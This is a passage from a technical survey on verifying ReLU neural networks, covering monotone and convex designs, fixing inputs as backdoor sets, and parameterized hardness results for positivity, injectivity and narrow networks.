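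## Fixing inputs so that the rest of the network is monotone or convex

Some inputs have only two possible values, just as neurons have only two phases. For example, a loan application might record whether the customer owns a home or has ever gone bankrupt, along with amounts such as income and debt. If fixing a few yes/no inputs makes the network depend on all its other inputs in a simple way, we may be able to verify it without splitting any neurons.

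### Monotone networks and the corner argument

A network $f$ is monotone if raising any of its inputs never lowers the output. Suppose each input $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, so that the allowed inputs form a box. Then $f(l) \le f(x) \le f(u)$ for every allowed $x$, so the smallest output occurs at the corner $l$ and the largest at the opposite corner $u$. One evaluation of the network gives each bound exactly, however many neurons there are. If the output falls as some input rises, we swap that input's two limits.

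Now add $k$ binary inputs $b$, and suppose the network is monotone in $x$ for each fixed $b$. Since $f(b, x) \le f(b, u)$ in every case,

$$\max_{b,\,x} f(b, x) = \max_{b \in \{0,1\}^k} f(b, u).$$

Computing the upper bound takes $2^k$ evaluations, regardless of the number of other inputs. For $k = 10$, that is 1,024 evaluations. The binary inputs form a backdoor set, with the monotone functions as the base class and a single evaluation as the sub-solver.

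The corner property is a standard published result. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) use it to verify networks in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*. The formula with $k$ binary inputs follows directly from this property, but nobody seems to have published the formula as a result about backdoor sets.

For a classifier, the output that has to be monotone is the margin, which is a difference between two scores. It may fail to be monotone even if both scores are. Fingerhut and his co-authors handle such cases by building the network as a difference $f = g - h$ of two monotone networks. Then

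$$g(l) - h(u) \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; g(u) - h(l).$$

These bounds are quick to compute but can be loose, because each evaluates $g$ and $h$ at opposite corners. Take $f(x) = 1 - |x - 1|$ for $x$ between 0 and 2, whose output lies between 0 and 1. Writing it as $x - 2\max(0, x-1)$ gives bounds of −2 and 2, while writing it as $\min(x, 1) - \max(0, x - 1)$ gives −1 and 1. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the gap between the bounds is at least the total rise and fall of the output along any path on which no input decreases. In the example the output rises by 1 and then falls by 1, so no choice of $g$ and $h$ can give a gap smaller than 2.

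Every ReLU network is a difference of two monotone functions, since we can add a steep enough increasing function to it and then subtract the same function. Writing a network this way therefore gives a relaxation but does not make exact verification easy.

### Convex networks and lower bounds

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, introduced networks that are convex by design. With ReLU neurons, each layer computes

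$$z_{i+1} = \max(0,\; W_i z_i + U_i x + c_i),$$

where $z_i$ holds the outputs of the previous layer and no entry of $W_i$ is negative. The weights $U_i$, which connect the input directly to every layer, may have any sign. The final output is a sum of the last layer's neurons with non-negative weights, plus an affine function of $x$. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, and so does applying $\max(0, \cdot)$ to one, so every neuron is convex in $x$.

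We can find the smallest output of such a network by solving one linear program, with no binary variables for the neurons. We replace each neuron's equation with the two inequalities $z_{i+1} \ge W_i z_i + U_i x + c_i$ and $z_{i+1} \ge 0$, and minimise the output. The program also allows values of $z$ above the true ones, but these cannot lower the output, because all the later weights on $z$ are non-negative, so the minimum is exact. The rule of Xu and colleagues for the last hidden layer relies on the same sign condition, which here holds in every layer.

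A partially input convex network is convex in $x$ for every fixed value of its other inputs $b$. The inputs $b$ pass through separate, unrestricted layers, whose outputs may shift the signals on the convex path or multiply them by non-negative factors. *Constitutive Priors for Inverse Design* (2026) gives a short proof by induction over the layers that this preserves convexity in $x$. Fixing $b$ makes the shifts and factors constant, which leaves an ordinary input convex network. If $b$ consists of $k$ binary inputs, proving that the output stays above a threshold takes $2^k$ linear programs, one for each setting of $b$. Amos and his co-authors published the linear program for a single setting, and the count of $2^k$ is a direct deduction from it.

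They consider the linear program impractical for large networks because it has a variable for every neuron. A proof may not need the exact minimum, though. A tangent plane to a convex function never rises above it, so for any point $x_0$ with slope vector $s$,

$$f(x) \ge f(x_0) + s \cdot (x - x_0).$$

The smallest value of the right-hand side over a box is a simple sum. If it exceeds the threshold, one forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to verify that case. If it doesn't, the verifier can combine several tangent planes, as in a minimization method that Amos and colleagues describe.

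Convexity helps with only one label in a two-class decision. If $f$ is the margin for one label, the margin for the other is $-f$, and both are convex only if $f$ is affine. For example, a designer can make robustness easy to prove for inputs labelled "fraud", but then the proofs for "not fraud" need upper bounds on a convex function.

### Why upper bounds on convex networks are hard

Soltanalian gives an example that shows how hard these upper bounds can be. Take any graph, give each node $i$ an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and let the network compute

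$$f(x) = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} \bigl[\max(0, x_i - x_j) + \max(0, x_j - x_i)\bigr] = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} |x_i - x_j|.$$

This network has one hidden layer and is convex. With all inputs but one fixed, the output is convex in the remaining input, so it is largest at 0 or 1. We can therefore move each input in turn to whichever endpoint gives the larger output, reaching a corner of the box without ever lowering the output. At a corner, $f$ counts the edges between the nodes at 0 and the nodes at 1, so its maximum is the graph's maximum cut, which is NP-hard to compute.

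For a triangle, any division of the nodes into two groups cuts at most two of the three edges, so the maximum is 2. The minimum is 0, whenever all three inputs are equal. A linear program finds the minimum for a graph of any size, but finding the maximum for 100 nodes may require comparing $2^{99}$ ways of dividing them.

Froese and colleagues find a similar contrast when they measure how steep an input convex network can be. For a network with $d$ inputs, $2d$ linear programs give the steepest slope in any single input. Their method uses $2^d$ linear programs to find the fastest change when all inputs move at once, each by the same amount up or down.

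### When the fixed inputs are continuous

For an input such as income, which has infinitely many values, we can cut the range into intervals, evaluate the network at the middle of each, and bound the error. Suppose that moving each of the $k$ fixed inputs by at most $\delta$ changes the output by at most $L\delta$. If the intervals have width $2\delta$ and the network is monotone in $x$, no output can exceed the value computed for its interval by more than $L\delta$:

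$$f(b, x) \le f(b_{\text{mid}}, u) + L\delta.$$

With three inputs between 0 and 1, $L = 10$ and an acceptable error of 0.1, $\delta$ is 0.01, so each range needs 50 intervals and the bound takes 125,000 evaluations. Ten such inputs would take about $10^{17}$ evaluations, compared with 1,024 for ten binary inputs. Froese and his co-authors prove that computing the smallest valid $L$ is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Any larger value is also valid but requires narrower intervals.

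If the network is monotone in $x$ and convex in the $k$ other inputs, checking continuous values of those $k$ inputs takes no more evaluations than checking binary ones. The endpoint argument from the maximum-cut example applies to them, so the largest output over the box can be found exactly, without dividing their ranges into intervals, by taking the largest of $2^k$ corner values. This too is a deduction from the two published arguments.

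Splitting ranges into cells need not take much computation when the system and the network are both monotone. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) verify systems that change step by step, such as traffic networks. They train a monotone network as a barrier certificate, a function that is low on the starting states and high on the unsafe ones. No step of the system can raise its value from low to high. Because the system is also monotone, checks on the boundaries of finitely many cells cover all the states in between. Under mild assumptions about the cells, the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the number of state variables.

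They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. The method assumes that increasing any variable of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. It doesn't use a set of exceptional inputs, so the result supports the choice of base class but doesn't show whether small sets of such inputs exist.

### Finding the inputs to fix

For a trained network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = \sum_i a_i \max(0, w_i \cdot x + c_i)$, the slope in input $\ell$ is the sum of $a_i w_{i\ell}$ over the active neurons. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, give each neuron a binary variable for whether it is active and use a mixed-integer program to find the smallest slope anywhere in the input box. If that slope is at least 0, the output never falls as input $\ell$ rises; otherwise, the solver returns a point where it does. With 100 neurons, this took less than four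 seconds on a machine with 48 processor cores. For deeper networks, they check the layers two at a time and train the network so that each pair is monotone by itself.

Liu et al. use this test for inputs that ought to be monotone. We could also run it on every input, in both directions, and add those whose slope changes sign to the set to be fixed. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that instead visits every region where the network is linear and checks the signs of the slopes. This also shows where in the box monotonicity fails, but the number of regions can be enormous.

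Testing inputs one at a time may miss a much smaller set. Let $b$ be binary, let $x_1, \ldots, x_m$ lie between 0 and 1, and take

$$f(b, x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \bigl[\max(0, x_i - b) - \max(0, x_i + b - 1)\bigr].$$

When $b = 0$, the output is the sum of the $x_i$, and when $b = 1$, it is minus that sum. Fixing $b$ alone is therefore enough to make the output monotone in every $x_i$. The test would instead select all $m$ of the $x_i$ and leave out $b$, because the slope in every $x_i$ changes sign and the slope in $b$ never does. The SAT results on mixed base classes concern the same situation, where different assignments lead to different easy problems. Finding a small set in that setting can be W[2]-hard. Nobody seems to have proved a corresponding theorem for networks.

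Even checking a candidate set is hard. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that deciding whether a trained network is monotone is coNP-complete, as is certifying robustness. The hardness proof turns a logical formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere, and so is monotone, if the formula is unsatisfiable. For SAT, brute-force search puts detection in XP, because a solver can quickly recognise a Horn formula. Here the problem is coNP-complete even for $k = 0$, when nothing is fixed and the question is whether the network itself is monotone, so detection is not in XP unless P equals NP. However, a user has to compute a certificate only once, since monotonicity over the whole input domain speeds up every later query.

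Convexity is easier to check in networks with one hidden layer. Where a neuron in such a network switches between active and inactive, it bends the output upwards if its output weight is positive and downwards if the weight is negative. Froese and colleagues show that it is enough to group the neurons that switch in the same place and check that each group bends the output upwards overall, which takes polynomial time. With two or more hidden layers, checking convexity is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs.

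The shallow case also suggests fixing all the inputs that feed neurons with negative output weights. This makes those neurons constant, so only convex terms remain. In a dense layer, every input feeds those neurons, so the idea helps only when connections are sparse.

### Building the property in

Wurm regards monotone designs as the reasonable response to the difficulty of checking. The simplest design allows only non-negative weights. But Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) point out in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that a ReLU network with non-negative weights computes only convex functions. Its output can rise more and more steeply, but it cannot rise and then level off the way $\min(x, 1)$ does.

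They prove that non-positive weights solve this problem, and that ReLU networks with such weights and at least four layers can approximate any monotone function. Putting a negative weight before and after a ReLU keeps the function increasing but makes it concave instead of convex, as in $\min(x, 1) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The $k$ exceptional inputs can go through an ordinary network whose outputs shift the constants in the monotone part, so fixing those inputs also fixes the shifts.

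Liu and colleagues instead train an ordinary network with a penalty on negative slopes, and increase the penalty until the mixed-integer program certifies that the network is monotone. This allows more varied networks. In one certified network, 42,972 of 100,000 paths from the monotone inputs to the output had a negative product of weights, so checking the signs alone would not have proved it monotone.

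Training with the penalty does not by itself guarantee that a network is monotone. Liu and his co-authors trained a network this way on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records used to predict reoffending. For one record, the predicted risk rose when they increased any one of the four relevant inputs alone, but a combined change to several inputs still violated monotonicity.

### What monotonicity costs

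Fingerhut and his co-authors compared their networks with unrestricted ones on small regression tasks. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, the share of the variation a model explains. The largest drop was from 0.9998 to 0.9895. The table gives results for eight-layer networks trained on a function of one variable. Its middle column shows the width of the computed bounds divided by the width of the output range found by sampling. CROWN and α-CROWN are relaxations that the verifier α,β-CROWN builds on.

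| Method | Relative width of bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two corners | 1.053 | 0.21 ms |
| CROWN | 1.264 | 53.8 ms |
| α-CROWN | 1.002 | 4,330 ms |

The corner bounds were much looser on shallow networks. With two layers, they were on average 5.9 times as wide as the sampled range in one test, compared with 1.08 times for another standard relaxation applied to an unrestricted network. Penalising wide bounds during training helps, but a heavy penalty also flattens the function. On a model of connected water tanks, the heaviest penalty cut $R^2$ from 0.9999 to 0.86.

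Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, tested a design that learns an increasing curve for each connection. Its accuracy was 69.6% on COMPAS and 68.7% on chest X-rays, against 69.5% and 70.1% for the best earlier monotone methods. These figures compare only monotone methods, so they do not show how much requiring monotonicity reduces accuracy. The restriction can help when the true function is increasing. On synthetic functions of six variables, their design had a median squared error of 0.05, while the same kind of network without the restriction overfitted and its error exceeded 16,000.

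There is less evidence on partially convex networks. Amos and colleagues found that one scored slightly higher than an ordinary network at assigning tags to bibliographic entries (0.415 against 0.396). But their network was convex in the tags and not constrained to be convex in the text, so the result is weak evidence about networks that are convex in most of their inputs.

The standard datasets also suggest that the sets to be fixed may be large. The table uses Liu and colleagues' counts of the inputs that ought to be monotone. The last column assumes that all the other inputs are binary, which is optimistic.

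| Dataset | Inputs | Monotone | Others ($k$) | Evaluations ($2^k$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 13 | 4 | 9 | 512 |
| Loan defaults | 28 | 5 | 23 | 8.4 million |
| Blog comments | 276 | 8 | 268 | about $5 \times 10^{80}$ |

A trained network may be monotone in more inputs than its designers required. A specification can also reduce $k$, because only the inputs it allows to vary count. To prove that no change in income, debt or home ownership within given limits would get a particular applicant's loan refused, a verifier can fix the other 25 or so inputs at that applicant's values. If the network is monotone in income and debt, two evaluations are enough.

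## Limits on inputs, width and depth

Monotone and convex networks are easy to verify because of the shape of the functions they compute. Most networks are neither monotone nor convex, so a verifier might instead reduce the problem until what remains is small enough to verify easily. It could fix all but a few inputs, or eliminate neurons until each layer has only a few left. Both methods work in some cases, but neither is guaranteed to work in general, because even a small network can encode a hard logical formula.

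### A formula inside a network

Soltanalian turns any formula with three literals per clause into a network with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1. The value of a literal is $x_i$, or $1 - x_i$ if the variable is negated. A clause whose literals have the values $a$, $b$ and $c$ gets four neurons, which together add

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\Bigl[\max(0, a - \tfrac12) + \max(0, b - \tfrac12) + \max(0, c - \tfrac12)\Bigr] - \max\Bigl(0, \tfrac{a + b + c - 1}{3}\Bigr)$$

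to the output. Take the clause $(x \lor \lnot y \lor z)$ with $x = 1$, $y = 1$ and $z = 0$. Its literals have the values 1, 0 and 0. The first neuron outputs 1/2, which adds 1/3 to the network's output, and the other three neurons output 0. The table gives the result for any number of true literals.

| True literals | First three neurons add | Fourth neuron adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
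| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

When every input is 0 or 1, the output is therefore one third of the number of true clauses.

Allowing inputs strictly between 0 and 1 does not raise the maximum output. If none of a clause's literal values exceeds 1/2, its first three neurons output 0, so the clause adds nothing. Otherwise, $k$ of the values exceed 1/2, and these add up to some $S$. The first three neurons add $(2S - k)/3$ and the fourth subtracts at least $(S - 1)/3$, which leaves at most $(S - k + 1)/3$. No value exceeds 1, so $S \le k$ and the clause adds at most 1/3. Rounding every input to 0 or 1 makes such a clause true, so rounding never lowers the output.

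For a formula with $m$ clauses, the output reaches $m/3$ if the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise never exceeds $(m-1)/3$. Proving that the output never exceeds $(m-1)/3$ is therefore equivalent to proving the formula unsatisfiable.

These networks have backdoor sets much smaller than their number of neurons. One such set contains one literal neuron for each of the $n$ variables. Fixing that neuron's phase puts the variable's input above or below 1/2, which also determines the phases of all other literal neurons for that variable. Once all $n$ phases are fixed, only the fourth neuron of each clause can still switch. Its output weight is negative, so a linear program finds the largest output exactly. Verification therefore takes at most $2^n$ linear programs instead of $2^{4m}$.

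A backdoor set of the formula can give a smaller one. If $k$ variables are a backdoor set to Horn, a verifier can set the corresponding $k$ inputs to 0 or 1 in all $2^k$ ways and solve a Horn formula in each case. It can ignore other values of those inputs because rounding never lowers the output. Both deductions follow directly from Soltanalian's theorem. The second extends the earlier results on detecting backdoor sets to these networks, but only for a sub-solver that recognises the formula inside the network. It does not show how hard detection is when the sub-solver is a relaxation.

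### Random noise on the weights

The construction uses exact weights such as 2/3 and −1, whereas trained weights are rarely such simple numbers. Hard networks might therefore be rare and depend on exact weights, in which case a little random noise would make them easy. Noise has this effect in linear programming, where the simplex method is slow on some specially built problems but fast on average after a small random change to any problem.

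Soltanalian proves that noise gives no such guarantee here. He adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005) to every weight and constant, then rounds the results to a fine grid. If an exact verifier ran in expected polynomial time after this noise, whatever the starting network, then every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm with a small chance of error, which few researchers expect. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and at most three inputs per neuron.

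The construction above is not enough for the proof, because the largest output for an unsatisfiable formula may fall short of $m/3$ by only 1/3, and noise in thousands of weights could hide so small a difference. Soltanalian therefore starts from Johan Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. The largest output is then $m/3$ in the first case and at most $0.3m$ in the second. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of $m/60$, or about $0.017m$, on each side.

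On average, the noise moves the output by less than $0.01m$. Because the margin and the effect of the noise both grow in proportion to $m$, the same noise level works for networks of any size. The chance that the noise changes the correct answer is at most $e^{-m/8}$, which is below 0.04% for $m = 64$ clauses, the smallest number the proof uses.

Soltanalian illustrated this with networks made of up to 128 copies of an eight-clause block. He measured the noise level at which the proof's guarantee fails half the time. As the network grew, this level stayed near 0.0011 when every block had one clause that must be false, but fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when only one block did.

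The theorem concerns worst-case starting networks, not typical trained ones, and assumes no noise in the input box or the threshold. It does not rule out that much larger noise would help, or that fast methods exist for special classes, such as networks with few unstable neurons or a fixed number of inputs.

### Few free inputs

Soltanalian's networks need one input for each variable of the formula, but in many specifications only a few inputs can vary, such as a loan applicant's income and debt.

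With $d$ free inputs, a verifier can list every region of input space on which the network is linear. For one hidden layer of $n$ neurons, the list has at most about $n^d$ entries, because each neuron switches phase along a hyperplane, which is a line when $d = 2$ and a plane when $d = 3$. Within each region, the sums in the second layer are again linear, so that layer cuts each region into at most about $n^d$ smaller ones, and later layers do the same. The verifier uses linear programs to discard empty pieces along the way, then checks each remaining region with one more linear program per inequality in the specification.

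If a network has $l$ layers, counting the output layer, this takes about $n^{(l-1)d}$ steps. With 100 neurons in one hidden layer, that is $10^4$ steps for two inputs and $10^{20}$ for ten. The exact maximum number of regions is lower. With two inputs, each neuron defines a line, and 100 lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 regions, even though 100 neurons have about $10^{30}$ combinations of phases. At a millisecond per linear program, a verifier could check all 5,051 regions in about five seconds. With ten inputs, the maximum is about $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ regions, which would take about 600 years.

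Region enumeration is an XP algorithm for any fixed number of layers. Whether an FPT algorithm exists was an open problem in 2025. Froese and colleagues have since answered this question for positivity, a basic verification task that asks whether the output is positive for at least one input. Answering "no" means proving that the output never exceeds 0. They prove that positivity is W[$l-1$]-hard when $d$ is the parameter, so an FPT algorithm is very unlikely even with one hidden layer.

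### Hiding a clique in a few inputs

To prove hardness for small $d$ with one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues reduce from Multicolored Clique, because using one input for each variable of a formula would make $d$ too large. Given a graph whose nodes have $k$ colours, Multicolored Clique asks for one node of each colour such that all $k$ chosen nodes are adjacent to one another. The problem is W[1]-hard in $k$. The network has one input for each colour, and the value of that input represents a node.

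Take three colours, with two nodes each, and give every node its own number:

- red nodes 1 and 2
- blue nodes 4 and 8
- green nodes 13 and 21

Suppose the edges are 1–4, 1–13, 4–13, 2–8 and 8–21. For each node with number $v$, the network adds a narrow spike to its output:

$$8\max(0, x - v + \tfrac18) - 16\max(0, x - v) + 8\max(0, x - v - \tfrac18).$$

This spike takes three neurons. It equals 1 when $x = v$ and falls to 0 once $x$ is 1/8 away on either side. For each edge, three more neurons make a similar spike as a function of the sum of two inputs. The edge 1–4, for example, has a spike where the red and blue inputs add up to 5.

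The inputs $(1, 4, 13)$ hit three node spikes and three edge spikes, which add up to 6. The inputs $(2, 8, 21)$ hit three node spikes but only two edge spikes, because nodes 2 and 21 are not adjacent, so the total is 5. Subtracting 5 at the output gives 1 for the first set of inputs and 0 for the second. The output is positive only if all six spikes are positive, which requires each input to be close to the number of a node and the three nodes to form a clique.

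The spike for an edge depends only on the sum of its two node numbers. If the red nodes were 1 and 2 and the blue nodes 3 and 4, the spike for the edge 1–4 would be at 5, and the non-adjacent nodes 2 and 3 would trigger it too because they also sum to 5. Froese and colleagues avoid this by choosing numbers whose pairwise sums all differ. These numbers need to grow only about as fast as the cube of the number of nodes, so the weights stay small.

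The finished network has $k$ inputs and three neurons for each node and edge of the graph. An algorithm for positivity that is FPT in $d$ would therefore give one for Multicolored Clique that is FPT in $k$. The problem stays hard for sparse networks, because no neuron here has more than two inputs. Approximating the largest output is also hard. That output is either 1 or at most 0, so an algorithm that estimated it to within any constant factor would distinguish the two cases.

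Froese and colleagues also used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that region enumeration is close to optimal, but OpenAI and Anthropic refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as the next section explains. Even before that, it was not known whether an algorithm could take, for example, $n^{d/2}$ steps. For 100 neurons and ten inputs, that would be $10^{10}$ steps instead of $10^{20}$.

### Why depth makes it harder

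With a second hidden layer, a network can solve the hitting set problem that made weak backdoor sets hard to detect. If the elements $p, q, r, s, t, u$ are numbered from 1 to 6, the three sets from the earlier example become $\{1, 2, 3\}$, $\{1, 4, 5\}$ and $\{2, 4, 6\}$. The network needs two inputs to search for two elements that hit all three sets.

For each input, the first hidden layer makes a spike for each element. For each set, the second layer adds the spikes of that set's elements and caps the total at 1. The output is the sum of the capped totals minus 2. The inputs $(1, 2)$ hit all three sets and give an output of 1. The inputs $(1, 3)$ miss the last set and give 0. Since hitting set is W[2]-hard in the number of chosen elements, positivity with two hidden layers is W[2]-hard in $d$. Each further layer can evaluate another level of "and" or "or", which gives hardness for the next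 level of the W-hierarchy.

The problem is NP-hard even with one input if the number of layers is unlimited. The input can encode a number in base $n$ whose $k$ digits identify $k$ variables. The first $k$ hidden layers extract the digits one at a time, and the later layers evaluate a formula on them. Region enumeration takes about $n^{l-1}$ steps for a single input. Froese and colleagues prove that there is no FPT algorithm with $l$ as the parameter either, unless W[1] equals FPT.

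### Zonotope containment

Positivity with one hidden layer is also a geometry problem. A zonotope is the set of all sums $t_1 w_1 + \cdots + t_n w_n$, where the $w_i$ are fixed vectors and each $t_i$ lies between 0 and 1. To go as far as possible in a direction $x$, we include every vector with $w_i \cdot x > 0$ and leave out the rest, so the furthest reach is

$$\sum_i \max(0, w_i \cdot x).$$

A layer of ReLU neurons without bias terms, with its outputs added up, computes how far a zonotope reaches in the direction given by the input. If some output weights are 1 and the others −1, the network's output is the reach of one zonotope minus the reach of another. This output is at most 0 in every direction if and only if the first zonotope lies inside the second.

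For example, take the network

$$\max(0, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2).$$

The first zonotope is the line segment from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, and the second is the unit square. The segment lies inside the square, so the output is never positive. If we replace the first neuron with $\max(0, 2x_1)$, the segment ends at $(2, 0)$, outside the square, and the output at $x = (1, 0)$ is 1.

The hardness proof for positivity still works when all constants are zero, so Froese and colleagues could also settle the complexity of zonotope containment by showing that deciding whether one zonotope sticks out of another is W[1]-hard in the dimension $d$. Engineers use zonotopes in robotics and control, for instance to describe the states a system can reach.

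A randomised algorithm gives a faster, approximate solution to the related problem of finding the point of a zonotope farthest from the origin. It replaces the $n$ vectors that generate the zonotope with roughly $d \log d / \epsilon^2$ new ones, which changes the shape by a factor of at most $1 + \epsilon$, and then lists the corners of the simpler zonotope. Its running time is FPT in $d$ for each fixed $\epsilon$. For a network with one hidden layer and positive output weights, the distance from the origin to this farthest point is the steepest slope of the output.

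### Injectivity, where few inputs do help

A layer of neurons is injective if different inputs always produce different outputs. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that deciding whether a single ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete, but fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs $d$.

A layer with two inputs and three neurons that compute $\max(0, x_1)$, $\max(0, x_2)$ and $\max(0, -x_1 - x_2)$ is not injective. Only the first neuron is active at $(3, -1)$ and $(3, -2)$, so both points give $(3, 0, 0)$. A layer with $d$ inputs is injective if and only if, in every region, the weight vectors of the active neurons include $d$ linearly independent vectors.

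The algorithm looks for a region that breaks this rule. It keeps a list of neurons that it assumes to be active, which starts out empty, and repeats these steps:

1. Consider the neurons whose weight vectors would add a new direction to the list. If a linear program finds an input where they are all inactive and the listed neurons are active, the layer is not injective.
2. Otherwise, at least one of them is active wherever the listed neurons are. By Helly's theorem, a result about overlapping convex sets, some group of at most $d + 1$ of these neurons already has this property.
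3. Try adding each neuron in that group to the list in turn. If the list reaches $d$ independent directions, abandon that branch.

The search tree has at most about $(d+1)^d$ branches, however many neurons the layer has. For $d = 10$ that is about $2.6 \times 10^{10}$, while $n^d$ is $10^{20}$ for 100 neurons and $10^{30}$ for 1,000. As in the search for backdoor sets to Horn, at every step there is a small group of candidates, at least one of which must be right. There is no such small group for positivity, because the sign of the output can depend on all the active neurons, not just $d$ of them.

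The advantage disappears with another hidden layer. Let $f$ be any network with one hidden layer, and build a new network that copies its input $x$ to the output, together with the number

$$t - 2\max(0, t) + 2\max(0, t - f(x)),$$

where $t$ is an extra input. If $f(x) = 1$, then $t = -1$ and $t = 1$ both give −1, so the new network is not injective. If $f$ is never positive, this number always rises with $t$ and the new network is injective. Checking injectivity of the new network thus decides positivity of $f$.

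Checking whether a network's output is zero everywhere takes polynomial time with one hidden layer, using the same grouping of neurons that checks convexity. With one more layer, it becomes as hard as checking positivity, because $\max(0, f)$ is zero everywhere exactly when $f$ is never positive. The table gives the complexity of four questions when $d$ is the parameter.

| Question | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
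|---|---|---|
| Is the output ever positive? | W[1]-hard | W[2]-hard |
| Does the output take every real value? | W[1]-hard | W[2]-hard |
| Do two inputs ever give the same outputs? | FPT | W[1]-hard |
| Is the output ever non-zero? | polynomial | W[1]-hard |

### Narrow layers

Limiting the number of neurons in each layer seems more promising. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study networks with one input between 0 and 1 and any number of layers. If every layer has one neuron, the output only rises or only falls as the input increases. With L hidden layers, the output has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces, so verification takes polynomial time. With four neurons per layer, verification is NP-complete. The complexity for two or three neurons per layer is unknown, although Bournez and colleagues conjecture that verification is NP-hard with two.

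The proof stores a whole assignment in one real number. In base 4, the $i$th digit after the point is 1 if the $i$th variable is true and 3 if it is false. If the first variable is true and the second is false, the input is $1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16$.

The network reads the first digit with a function that is 1 up to $x = 1/2$, rises to 3 at $x = 3/4$ and then stays there. At $x = 7/16$ the function gives 1. Multiplying $x$ by 4 and subtracting this digit gives 3/4, whose first digit is 3, so the same few neurons can read the second variable. Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves a gap in which the function can rise gradually. Ordinary binary digits would not work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at $x = 1/2$ and a ReLU network's output cannot jump.

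A second number serves as a flag. For each clause, the network sets the flag to 3/4 and reads all the digits in turn. It subtracts 3/4 when it finds a true literal, and it moves every digit it has read to the end of the number so that the next clause can use it again. Consider the formula

$$(y_1 \lor \lnot y_2) \land (\lnot y_1 \lor y_2)$$

and the input 7/16. The first clause is true, so its flag drops to 0. The second is false, so its flag stays at 3/4, which is the network's output. The input 5/16 makes both variables true, and the output is 0. If earlier clauses were false, the network keeps a record of them in later digits of the flag, so the output is 0 only if every clause is true.

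This uses three neurons per layer, which is enough for NP-completeness if the input has to be a valid encoding. But a specification usually allows every number in an interval, including numbers such as 0.6 that do not stand for any assignment. Bournez and colleagues detect these with the function

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} 4x - 1 & \text{if } 1/4 \le x < 1/2, \\ 4x - 3 & \text{if } 3/4 \le x \le 1, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

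Each application of $F$ removes a valid first digit. For example, 7/16 goes to 3/4 and then to 0, while 0.6 goes to 1 and stays there. After $n$ applications, the result is 0 only for the $2^n$ valid encodings. A ReLU network has to replace the jumps in $F$ with steep ramps, which create some false zeros close to shorter encodings. Another step fills in the missing digits so that the network still tests a complete assignment near these points. The fourth neuron in each layer carries the result of this test to the end, where the network adds it to the number of false clauses. The output reaches 0 if the formula is satisfiable and otherwise stays at 1/2 or above.

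The ramps must be extremely steep because later layers magnify small errors. For 10 variables and 40 clauses, their width is about $10^{-1482}$. The theorem allows this because the number of bits needed to write the weights grows only polynomially with the size of the formula. Deployed networks have far less precision. Standard 64-bit arithmetic keeps 53 significant bits, enough for the digits of about 26 variables. The theorem therefore rules out a general method for verifying narrow networks in exact arithmetic, but it does not show that they are hard to verify in practice.

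### Why small treewidth does not help

These networks also have small treewidth. In the graph with a node for each neuron and an edge for each weight, any two neighbouring layers have at most eight nodes in total. Taking each pair of neighbouring layers as a bag gives a tree decomposition of width at most 7, however deep the network is. For formulas, a bound like this was enough for a linear-time algorithm.

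That algorithm relied on small tables, since eight true-or-false variables have at most 256 combinations of values. The same method works for a binarised network with four neurons per layer, because each layer has only 16 possible outputs. But a ReLU neuron outputs a real number. In the construction above, one neuron encodes all $n$ variables, so its table would need $2^n$ rows, or about $10^{15}$ for 50 variables.

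ReLU networks of bounded treewidth are therefore not a base class unless P equals NP. So the results on backdoor sets to bounded treewidth and on backdoor treewidth do not apply to the graph of neurons in a ReLU network.

### Combining fixed variables with a small remainder

Restricting the number of free inputs can still help when that number is a small constant. Suppose a specification lets ten yes/no inputs and two real-valued inputs vary, and the network has one hidden layer of 100 neurons. For each of the $2^{10}$ settings of the yes/no inputs, region enumeration needs at most 5,051 linear programs per output inequality. That is about 5.2 million linear programs in total, which take less than an hour and a half at a millisecond each. With ten real-valued inputs instead of two, the same method would need about $2 \times 10^{16}$. If the base class allows two free inputs, the ten yes/no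 inputs are a backdoor set in the first case. But if the number of free inputs may grow, no FPT algorithm can solve the problem that remains after fixing the backdoor inputs in general, unless W[1] equals FPT.

Leaving only a few unstable neurons in each layer has a similar limit. If a verifier fixes or stabilises neurons until each layer has at most four unstable ones, five layers have at most $2^{20}$ (about a million) combinations of phases, but fifty layers can have up to $2^{200}$. Verification therefore has an FPT guarantee when the parameter is the total number of unstable neurons, but not when it is the number per layer.

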